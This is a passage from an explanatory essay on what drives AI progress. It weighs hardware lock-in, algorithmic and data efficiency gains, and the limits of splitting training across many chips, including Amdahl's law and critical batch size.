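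Merrill and colleagues say there is still no consensus on whether switching to hybrids is worth the risk, but they list several from large developers, trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. According to *CLASP* (2026), industrial hybrids match or beat pure Transformers on standard tests and cost considerably less to train and run, although earlier hybrids did worse at deep reasoning.

Hardware therefore seems to lock researchers strongly into one kind of arithmetic but only fairly weakly into one design. The new recurrent layers work at scale because researchers simplified how the layers update their running summary, so that a GPU can process many tokens at once. An idea that can't be recast this way still faces the obstacles Barham and Isard described.

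Specialised chips have not pushed out general ones. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes growing specialisation, with new chips such as Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's Ironwood, but also failures, such as Dojo, which Tesla wound down in 2025. GPUs remain the default for training because of their software and generality, and the survey predicts no single winner. Still, these chips mostly run the same family of models, so their variety does little to help ideas outside that family.

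### Luck or merit

One reply to Hooker is that suiting parallel hardware is a real merit in a method if parallel hardware is what gets cheaper. Saphra and colleagues, who accept much of her account, explain why parallel hardware did get cheaper. For decades, smaller transistors also used proportionately less power. When this stopped, chip makers could no longer just speed up a single processor, so they built chips that do more things at once. Video games determined which parallel chip was ready first, but these physical limits would have led the industry to parallel chips anyway.

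That is a better argument for parallel computing in general than for the GPU. Capsule operations consist largely of many small matrix multiplications, which a chip could do in parallel, but they ran badly because the software was tuned for a few large ones.

An invented example shows how far the merit goes. The cost of a training run is

cost = FLOP needed ÷ (share of peak speed reached × peak FLOP per dollar)

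Suppose method A reaches 60% of peak speed on a GPU, while method B needs half as many FLOP but reaches only 7.5%. On GPUs, B costs four times as much as A, so a researcher who has only GPUs is right to choose A. On a chip with the same price and peak speed as the GPU that ran B at 60%, B would cost half as much as A does on the GPU.

For a company deciding which chip to develop, switching to B saves half of what it would spend on A, so an $80 million chip design pays for itself once that spending passes $160 million. Hooker cites an estimate of just over $12 million for training GPT-3, far too little to justify the chip. Budgets have since grown a great deal, so this kind of lock-in should weaken, unless the cost of designing chips and writing their software has grown as fast. But nobody knows in advance that B needs half the FLOP, and finding out means running B at scale on chips that suit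 it badly.

### What the two views predict

Hooker and Sutton disagree less than they seem to, because most of the methods she compares, including capsule networks, recurrent networks and Transformers, learn from data. If a new chip put one of these ahead of another, Sutton's claim about general methods would still hold. It would be evidence against his claim if a system built on expert rules overtook learning systems once it had chips designed for it. Deep Blue is perhaps the closest example, though it combined expert rules with large-scale search.

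The two views differ more over what happens when the hardware changes. If the amount of compute is what matters, a method that wins at scale today should keep winning on other chips. If Hooker is right, a new kind of cheap chip should change the ranking and revive some abandoned ideas, as GPUs revived neural networks. A fair test would compare methods at equal cost on several kinds of chip, with software tuned for each, but in 2020 Hooker complained that there was no cheap and easy way to run such comparisons.

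The two views also imply different things about how soon a new field gets a working system. On Sutton's view, cheaper compute should help every field. On Hooker's, a field whose problems suit matrix multiplication gets a working system quickly, while a field that needs some other calculation has to wait until somebody pays for the chips, and falling GPU prices do little to shorten the wait. Researchers may also be able to adapt a method to existing chips, as they did in the hybrid models by changing the recurrent network to suit the GPU. Even so, by the dates that Merrill and colleagues cite, the classical recurrent network dates to 1990, and the first version that runs well in parallel only to 2017.

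## The case that algorithms and data account for much of the gain

The Transformer suited the available chips, but chips don't explain all the improvement since it appeared in 2017. Developers also learned to choose better training text, to divide a budget better between model size and data, and to train small models to imitate large ones. Some researchers think these changes account for much of the progress usually credited to scale. Most of them accept that compute matters, but doubt that buying more of it is still the best way to improve models.

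### Small models that beat larger ones

Hooker made this case in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). According to Fortune (2026), she argued that smaller models with better training techniques can outperform much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post about the paper, gives two of her examples. Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, does better on tests than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that small models regularly overtook bigger ones.

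In the slides for a 2025 lecture, *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker argues that good data can stand in for compute. Her group discarded the less useful parts of a text collection, trained on as little as 30% of it, and got a better model than with all of it. She also argues that adding parameters brings diminishing returns. The image network ResNet-50 lost only about 3% of its performance when 90% of its weights were removed after training by some methods, and the loss was mostly on rare or unusual examples. She concludes that developers use enormous resources to learn a small part of the data. Whether that is wasteful depends on the user, because a scientist's hardest questions are also rare cases.

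In her leaderboard comparison, the small models that win are newer than the large models they beat. The comparison therefore shows that training improved in the meantime, but not that a small model beats a large one built with the same techniques. She also says in her slides that the largest models rank higher on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of training compute. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens takes as much training compute as one with 80 billion that reads 1.5 trillion. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains why developers now often train a smaller model for longer. Reaching the same quality this way costs more in training, but the smaller model is cheaper to run, which matters once running it becomes a large part of the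 total cost. Training compute can therefore grow while model size stays the same, as happened between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

### The forecasts and the results of 2026

Hooker went further in interviews about her company, Adaption Labs, which wants models that keep learning from use. In Observer's *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.’s Conventional Wisdom* (2026), she predicted that no leading lab would quadruple the size of its model in the next year and that algorithmic innovation would drive progress. She told The Indian Express that "scaling laws are broken now" and told Hindustan Times that the Transformer was saturated.

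Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* reports that he thought a hundred times more scale would help but not transform AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote in Fortune (2025) that pure scaling of data and compute might be hitting a wall. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who said in November 2024 that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities".

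The idea of a wall looks wrong by late 2026, given the acceleration in OpenAI's loss figures and its systems' results in mathematics. Hooker called the Transformer saturated in February and March, just as that acceleration began. She was mistaken, or at least too early, unless OpenAI has switched to another design without announcing it.

Hooker's emphasis on algorithms has held up better, since OpenAI credits long-term research as well as compute for the acceleration. Nobody can yet check the forecast about model size, because it runs until February 2027 and leading companies rarely publish parameter counts. In her slides, the highest-ranked Chatbot Arena model with a known count was DeepSeek-R1.

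Sutskever's view has held up best, perhaps because he accepts that more compute helps. A real test of his view would use a hundred times the compute with no change in method, and no company has a reason to run one.

The critics are right that a lower loss need not produce a better product. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they predict technical measures, not how useful a model is to its users. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

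### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare better algorithms with more compute by expressing algorithmic improvements as equivalent increases in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 250, the gain is 4. A developer who uses 1,000 units with the new method gets the result that would have taken 4,000 with the old one, and some researchers call this larger figure the effective compute.

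An improvement's gain may be the same at every scale, or it may grow with scale. In the invented example below, the old method needs 32 times the compute to halve its reducible loss. Improvement A needs a quarter of the old method's compute to reach any given loss. Improvement B makes the curve steeper, so halving the reducible loss takes only 16 times the compute.

| Reducible loss | Old method | Improvement A | Gain of A | Improvement B | Gain of B |
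|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 25 | 4 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 3,200 | 800 | 4 | 800 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 102,400 | 25,600 | 4 | 12,800 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 3,276,800 | 819,200 | 4 | 204,800 | 16 |

The benefit of improvement B depends on the scale of the run. A researcher with only enough compute for the run in the top row would choose A, but B is better for any run at least as large as those in the bottom two rows.

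Scale dependence also makes any single figure for the gain from new algorithms ambiguous. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later trains another with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is about 3.3. But if the company had used the new algorithms with the earlier budget of 10^25 FLOP, the old ones would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5. The rest of the apparent gain came from the larger budget.

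### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models in 2024. They estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the compute used in training grew about ten-million-fold. Because these gains multiply, it is fairer to compare them on a logarithmic scale, where algorithms account for a little under 40% of the growth in effective compute.

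Ho's team fitted a statistical model to published results, with performance depending on compute and date, rather than running the old and new algorithms side by side. They counted any improvement over time that compute didn't explain as progress in algorithms.

Parker Whitfill criticised this step in 2025 because the model treats every lab as having equally good algorithms at any given time, though some are clearly ahead. This can bias the estimate, since a lab chooses its compute partly by how good its algorithms are. If labs with better algorithms tend to train with less compute, for instance because they need less to get a publishable result, the model understates how useful large runs are and attributes too much of the gain to the date. If those labs use more compute, the bias runs the other way. In a review that Epoch AI published in February 2026, Ho accepts that the true rate of progress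 might be as much as nine times slower than his team estimated, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### What small experiments can account for

If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to identify which changes were responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to do this by ablation, changing one part of a system at a time and measuring how much worse it gets. They replaced parts of a small modern Transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older ones and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

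| Part of the model | What the newer version does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Shapes each neuron's output differently | 1.17 |
| Positional encoding | Represents word order by rotating the numbers for each word | 1.44 |
| Normalisation | Rescales numbers before each step instead of after | 1.87 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the size of the adjustments during training along a different curve | under 1.05 |
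| Optimiser | Adapts the size of the adjustment for each parameter | 1.67 |

None of these reaches a factor of two, and their combined effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects. The separate effects of four of them multiply to a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four at once worsened results by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so such a test exaggerates how much the modern engine matters.

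They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. At the loss they used for the ablations, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Some improvements are hard to test at this size, so they took estimates from other work: a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks), at most 3 for better data, and about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplying these estimates by the 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76, which is short of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

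One objection is that they tested too few innovations. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to a blogger who relied on their results, counts six tested innovations and more than 40 in the field. It estimates that one of the untested ones, the Muon optimiser, gives a gain of about 2x on its own. Many such gains together could close much of the gap, but it would take a very large number if they overlap as the tested ones did.

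### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale dependence. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and fitted a scaling law to each architecture. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute for the Transformer and about 31,000 times for the LSTM.

The Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM therefore grows as the target loss falls. At a reducible loss of 3.4, the advantage was a factor of 7.9. The fitted curves imply that getting from 3.4 down to 2.5 takes about 27 times more compute for the Transformer and about 98 times more for the LSTM. The advantage should then grow by a factor of about 3.6, which matches the reported advantage of 29 at the lower loss. At 2017 levels of compute, the reported advantage is about 77.

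The modern Transformer and a version with 2017-style parts had nearly the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089). So the many refinements since 2017 behaved like improvement A in the table above, while the move to the Transformer behaved like improvement B.

They identify one more scale-dependent change, in how to divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. By their formula, model size should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla work found that the two should grow about equally. The 2020 advice hardly mattered at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but the penalty for following it rose with scale, to a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies a factor of more than 40 at 10^25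 FLOP.

Extended to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their curves give this account:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenisers, untested innovations or an error in their own exponents could explain the difference. If Whitfill is right, there may be no difference to explain.

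### How far to trust the extrapolation

The figure of 3,360 rests on very small runs. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs of a type NVIDIA introduced in 2017. No run used much more than about 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs mostly used less. Extending the curves to 10^22 FLOP goes four orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. The first version of the paper extended them to about 10^23, which Epoch AI called "heroically extrapolating" in its review.

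Small changes in the exponents have large effects on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The first version, from November 2025, put the total at 6,930, including a factor of 2,700 from scale-dependent changes, according to figures quoted in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*. The 2026 revision halved the total but barely changed the scale-dependent share, which went from 89% to 88% on a log scale. So the claim that a few scale-dependent changes dominate seems more reliable than any particular total.

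The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, and better settings might steepen the LSTM's curve. Curves fitted to small models can also mislead, which is partly why Kaplan's team got the division of compute wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a recent survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and those built from small models unreliable.

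Other evidence supports their result, though. Two researchers who trained both kinds of network on speech in 2021 also found a steeper curve for the Transformer. Epoch AI, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, put the Transformer's advantage at a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a test of a forecast. After finding a design with a better exponent than the standard Transformer's, the researchers trained a model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the compute of their largest earlier run, and it landed on the predicted curve or slightly below it. A factor of eight is far short of ten thousand, but the advantage did keep growing beyond the range they had fitted.

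### How fast software improves

Epoch AI's review gathers the published estimates of how quickly better software, meaning algorithms and data together, cuts the compute needed to train a language model. The estimates range from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 a year. Much of the spread comes from thin data. Companies often keep their compute secret and tests become too easy within a few years, so some estimates come from a line fitted to only a handful of points, and one such line implied a factor of 30,000 a year.

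The review's best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which most published estimates leave out. Ho says the guess could change from day to day.

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the review points out, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet the two have broadly similar designs. Scale-dependent gains can explain part of the improvement, since training budgets grew enormously in between. The review attributes most of the rest, and perhaps most of the total, to better data.

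### Better data

Beren Millidge makes the fullest argument for this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers trained early language models on raw web pages with little checking. They now filter text heavily, mix sources carefully, and add synthetic data aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend a great deal on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

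Gundlach and colleagues could not test this because they measured loss on text from the same collection the models had trained on, so changing the collection would also have changed the test. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutton, and Han avoided this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by scoring models on questions instead. They picked one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models from scratch on every combination. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes gave 3.7.

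Data and algorithms together gave only about a 15-fold gain, judging by the reported joint rate of 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. The joint rate is about half of Ho's estimate. Gains from data and algorithms evidently don't fully multiply, just as gains from separate algorithms don't.

Patel and Han still consider work on models important. Large training runs can fail because the adjustments explode or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, or the links between chips clog. Much of the research on model design went into preventing such failures, so its main result was to make larger runs possible. A test at 10^19 FLOP shows little of that benefit, because the failures become more common as runs grow. Even so, Patel and Han's copy of GPT-3 was already unstable on one of the text collections. They also suspect filtering helps small models most, since a large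 model has room for mediocre text as well as good.

The choice of test also affects how the datasets rank. The questions are mostly multiple-choice and in plain English, so training on The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and scientific papers, gave worse results than training on an older collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. A programming test might well have reversed the order.

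When the researchers who made the checked forecast described earlier switched to better-filtered text, results improved by a constant factor, while the gain from the new design kept growing with scale. If that is typical, design matters more at the frontier than Patel and Han's small runs suggest. But this is one result, and Gundlach and colleagues mention theoretical work in which very good data selection also changes the shape of the curve. Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

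Filtering also has a limit, because there is only so much good text to select. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same web crawl. The two didn't test whether synthetic data can add to the supply of good text. Sutton and his co-founder think it can't, at least not usefully.

### Distillation

Small models also improve by distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the behaviour of an existing larger one. The simplest method is to have the large model write the training text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

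That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if one counts only the copy, but someone had to train BERT first. Distillation makes the results of a large run available with little compute, but it still requires the large run. Some of the small models in Hooker's examples may owe part of their strength to distillation from larger ones, and if so they are weak evidence against the value of scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits distillation with most of the fall in the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. This fall matters most for how widely people use models.

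Estimates of software progress count all this inconsistently. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, so Ho isn't convinced that data can explain the whole rate.

### Why "compute or ideas" is a poor choice of question

If the best algorithms help mainly at scale, the gain can't be divided neatly between algorithms and compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer in a tiny run, and hundreds of times as much in a large one. The extra compute would have improved results much less without the Transformer, whose advantage would have been modest at small scale.

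Even the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, with no new algorithm invented after the first year. The algorithm's advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

This fits Sutton's argument fairly well. He recommends methods that keep improving as compute grows, and a steeper scaling law is a precise form of that property. The Transformer did better by this criterion, but the LSTM was also a general learning algorithm with little built-in knowledge of language, so researchers could not have known which to scale just by preferring general methods. Somebody had to invent the Transformer and then test it at a size where its advantage showed.

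Testing an algorithmic improvement takes compute. An improvement that looks weak or even harmful in a small test may work best in a large run, and a lab that screens ideas only on small models will discard it. This also undercuts Hooker's hope that weaker returns to scale will bring academics back into the centre of the field. Researchers with a few GPUs can find constant gains such as improvement A, but they may miss those like B. People disagree about how much the same dependence on compute would slow AI systems that do AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

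Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training with 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have brought only about a 20-fold gain in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over the same period. For developers at the frontier, the gain from algorithms is in the thousands or more. Both estimates of the algorithmic gain count FLOP, so they leave out the Transformer's other advantage, which is that it keeps a GPU busier than older recurrent networks did. The gap between them is probably wider in dollars.

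The budget of a team building the first working system in a new field therefore affects how much it gains from algorithms, as well as how much compute it can buy. A team that trains its own small model from scratch gains little from the most important advances. It can gain much more by adapting or distilling a model that a richer developer has already trained, as speakers of small languages can with Meta's speech recogniser, if such a model exists and its owner allows it. A team that knows its field can also gain from better data, because it can choose good examples without a large cluster. In Patel and Han's small runs, that kind of work produced more than three times the gain of a better model recipe.

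## How well learning divides across many chips

A training run on a thousand chips is rarely a thousand times faster than the same run on one. Some calculations have to wait for the results of others, and the chips take time to send each other numbers. These delays limit how much extra chips can improve a model or shorten its training.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The classic case against machines with many processors comes from Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM. He noted that computers spent about 40% of their instructions on managing data, and that this work seemed to have to happen in order. He thought designers might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third. Any number of processors would then run at most five to seven times as fast as one. His paper contained no equations, but engineers now write the argument as

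S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

S is the speedup, N is the number of processors, and s is the share of the one-processor running time that must be done in sequence. If s is 1%, 1,000 chips give a speedup of about 91, and the speedup can't exceed 100 with any number of chips. The earlier figure of 2.6 for a layer of BERT comes from the same formula, with s at 39% and N unlimited.

Two decades later John Gustafson, in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in his three physics simulations had to run in order, so Amdahl's formula would have limited the speedups to about 110 to 200. Gustafson got higher speedups by making the problem bigger as he added processors. He argued that people with a more powerful machine usually keep the running time the same and use a finer grid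 or more time steps. As a first approximation, the part that has to run in order doesn't grow with the problem.

If that part takes a share s′ of the time on the parallel machine, his formula is

scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)·s′

With s′ at 1% and 1,000 chips, the speedup is 990. Both formulas are correct, and they give different results only because s′ is a share of the time on the large machine, while s is a share of the time on a single chip. One percent of the time on the large machine is about 0.001% of the time the enlarged job would take on a single chip, and Amdahl's formula also gives 990 if s is 0.001%.

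Learning suits Gustafson's approach because training a larger model or using a larger dataset is useful work, and scaling laws predict roughly how much it will help. But his speedup measures the work done rather than its benefit. If the exponent b in the scaling law is 0.1, a thousand times as much work only halves the reducible loss. Amdahl's formula applies instead when a team wants a model of fixed size sooner, perhaps a small one for a new field.

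### Four ways to split a training run

The simplest way to train on many chips is data parallelism. Training goes in steps, and each step uses a batch of examples.

1. Every chip starts the step with the same copy of the model.
2. Each chip takes a different share of the batch.
3. Each chip calculates the gradient for its share. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly.
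4. The chips average their gradients, and each one makes the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical.

If 64 chips each calculate a gradient from 16 examples, the average of those gradients is the same, apart from rounding, as the gradient one chip would calculate from all 1,024 examples. This holds for any network whose loss is a sum over examples.

However, a large model may not fit in one chip's memory. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB. Developers therefore also split the model itself across chips.

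Tensor parallelism splits each layer's table of parameters across chips, as in the two-chip matrix multiplication in the first section. The chips exchange partial sums in every layer, both when computing predictions and when computing corrections, so they need to be close together and connected by very fast links.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like an assembly line. The first chip passes its output to the second and starts on the next group of examples. The later chips are idle at the beginning of a step, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. With four chips and 12 groups of examples, each chip works for 12 of every 15 time slots, so it is idle a fifth of the time. With 60 groups the idle time falls to about 5%, but the groups must be smaller or the batch larger.

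Expert parallelism splits a mixture-of-experts model by placing its sub-networks, called experts, on different chips. Each token's data travels to the chips that hold the few experts chosen for it and then back. Any chip may have to send data to any other, which puts a heavy load on the network.

Large runs combine these methods. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's arrangement, in which each copy of the model occupies thousands of GPUs within one building. The copies sit in different buildings and exchange gradients once per step. Meta uses data parallelism between buildings because a message between them takes 30 times as long to arrive as one between GPUs in the same rack, and data parallelism tolerates this delay better than the other methods because its chips communicate less often.

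### The cost of exchanging gradients

If each gradient of the model with 70 billion parameters takes two bytes, one full set is 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits. A common way to add up the sets is the ring all-reduce. The chips form a ring, and each divides its gradients into as many pieces as there are chips. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on, until every piece holds the total from all the chips. The finished pieces then go round once more so that every chip has all of them.

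Each chip sends nearly the whole list twice, however many chips there are. On a link that carries 400 gigabits per second, the time is

2 × 1,120 ÷ 400 = 5.6 seconds

In Meta's large runs, a normal step takes about 20 seconds on average. If the chips stopped computing during a 5.6-second gradient exchange, each step would take 28% longer.

Splitting the model removes most of this communication time. If each copy is spread over 64 chips, each with its own link, a chip exchanges only its sixty-fourth of the gradients with the matching chips in the other copies. The 64 exchanges run at the same time and take about 0.09 seconds. This estimate leaves out the delay in starting each message, which matters more as the pieces get smaller. However, developers can also reduce waiting by running some of the exchange while the chips calculate.

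Larger models divide more efficiently across chips because the chips spend a smaller share of their time on communication. As a model gets wider, the data that a pipeline passes from chip to chip grows in proportion to the width, while the calculation grows with the square of the width (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of its time, a three-month run could not efficiently exceed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Past that point, moving data would take longer than calculating with it. Doing that much computation in three months would take about 2.6 million H100s running at peak speed, so the limit is high, and faster links would raise it.

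### How large a batch can usefully be

Data parallelism would have a second limit even if the links between chips were instant. Adding chips usually means using a bigger batch, and beyond some size a bigger batch barely speeds up training.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where this happens. A batch gives only an estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over all the examples the learner might see. The argument is easiest to follow with a single parameter. Let G be the true gradient, σ² the variance of the gradient from one example to the next, and h the curvature of the loss. The estimate from a batch of B examples has a variance of σ²/B. If the learner moves the parameter downhill by ε times this estimate, the expected change in the loss is about

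−ε·G² + ½·ε²·h·(G² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and noise makes it larger. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls on average by

(G²/2h) ÷ (1 + B_crit/B), where B_crit = σ²/G²

The critical batch size, B_crit, is the size at which the variance of the gradient estimate equals the squared norm of the true gradient. With a much smaller batch, noise dominates the estimate, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. The estimate is almost exact once the batch is much larger than B_crit, so doubling it again adds very little progress.

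The number of steps is inversely proportional to the progress each one makes, and the number of examples is the number of steps times B. Therefore

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the fewest steps that could reach the target, with an enormous batch, and E_min is the fewest examples, with a tiny one. If B_crit is 10,000, the trade-off looks like this:

| Batch size | Steps (S_min = 1) | Examples (E_min = 1) |
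|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples takes a hundred times as many chips, if each chip handles the same number of examples. Training then takes a tenth as many steps but uses ten times as much data, so 90% of the computation in the larger run is wasted.

The speedup from a batch of B examples, compared with a batch of one, also follows Amdahl's law for B processors, with serial fraction s = 1/(1 + B_crit). In the example, s is about 0.01%, so the speedup can never exceed about 10,000.

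The derivation looks only one step ahead, and McCandlish and colleagues admit that many of its assumptions are unfounded, but the trade-off curve fitted most of their training runs well. The critical batch size ranged from 20, for a small network that compressed pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for a program that played the video game Dota 2. It was generally larger for harder tasks, and it typically grew tenfold or more within a run as the model improved. It grows because almost any batch gives roughly the right direction for an update early in training, whereas later the remaining improvements are subtler and the direction from a small batch is mostly noise.

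For *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, data and training algorithm. In every combination, increasing the batch size at first reduced the number of training steps needed in proportion, then helped less and less, and finally stopped helping. The batch size at which the gains began to shrink varied enormously, depending on the training algorithm as well as the task. They found no evidence that large batches make the finished model worse, and traced much of the earlier disagreement on this question to researchers who had not retuned their settings for each batch size. Their networks were small by later standards, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

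### Batch sizes for language models

For language models, the limit on batch size depends mainly on how much data the model reads. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. By their fitted curves, a model ten times larger can use a batch only about 1.2 times larger if it reads the same amount of data, and about three times larger if it reads ten times as much. They define the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 20% more data than it would with perfect scaling. This is roughly a fifth of the size given by McCandlish and colleagues' definition, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

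*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) turns this result into a rule that a run on D tokens can use a batch of up to 22.91·D^0.47 tokens, or about 10 million for a trillion-token run. The rule comes from much shorter runs, so this is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one. For the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on, the rule gives about 35 million, and Epoch AI puts the batch DeepSeek used at 63 million.

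Under this rule, ten times the data allows a batch about three times larger, so the run needs about 3.4 times as many steps, which must happen one after another. Suppose a developer uses 100 times the compute, split evenly between a model ten times larger and ten times the data. Each step then needs about 30 times as much calculation. With 30 times the chips and perfect division, a step takes as long as before, and the whole run takes 3.4 times as long. To get back to the original time, the developer has to split each example across more chips by tensor or pipeline parallelism, which adds more communication overhead.

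A better training method can raise the limit. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit, the critical batch size, directly at different points in the training of two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. At each point, the researchers continued training from a saved copy of the model for 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes, and found the largest batch whose loss was about as low as that of the smaller ones. For both models, the critical size began near zero, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise statistic from 2018, which OpenAI had mentioned in its GPT-3 report, was too low by several orders of magnitude.

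They then trained the smaller model with a batch that started small and doubled twice early in the run. This run reached a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps than the original, so the original batch was smaller than necessary for most of training.

Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, also helps. AdamW, the usual one, scales the adjustment for each parameter separately. Two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, treat a layer's gradients as a table and account for how its rows and columns vary together. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports tests with batches of up to 100 million tokens, four times their normal size. Training remained stable with Muon and SOAP, but results got worse with AdamW.

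Judging by test scores, large batches seem to reduce model quality only slightly. Khona and colleagues used Muon to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters at three batch sizes. Its average coding score was 62.2 at the normal batch size, 63.7 at double that size and 61.9 at triple. Its average mathematics scores were 82.5, 81.6 and 81.5. These differences are small, and larger batches did not always lower the score.

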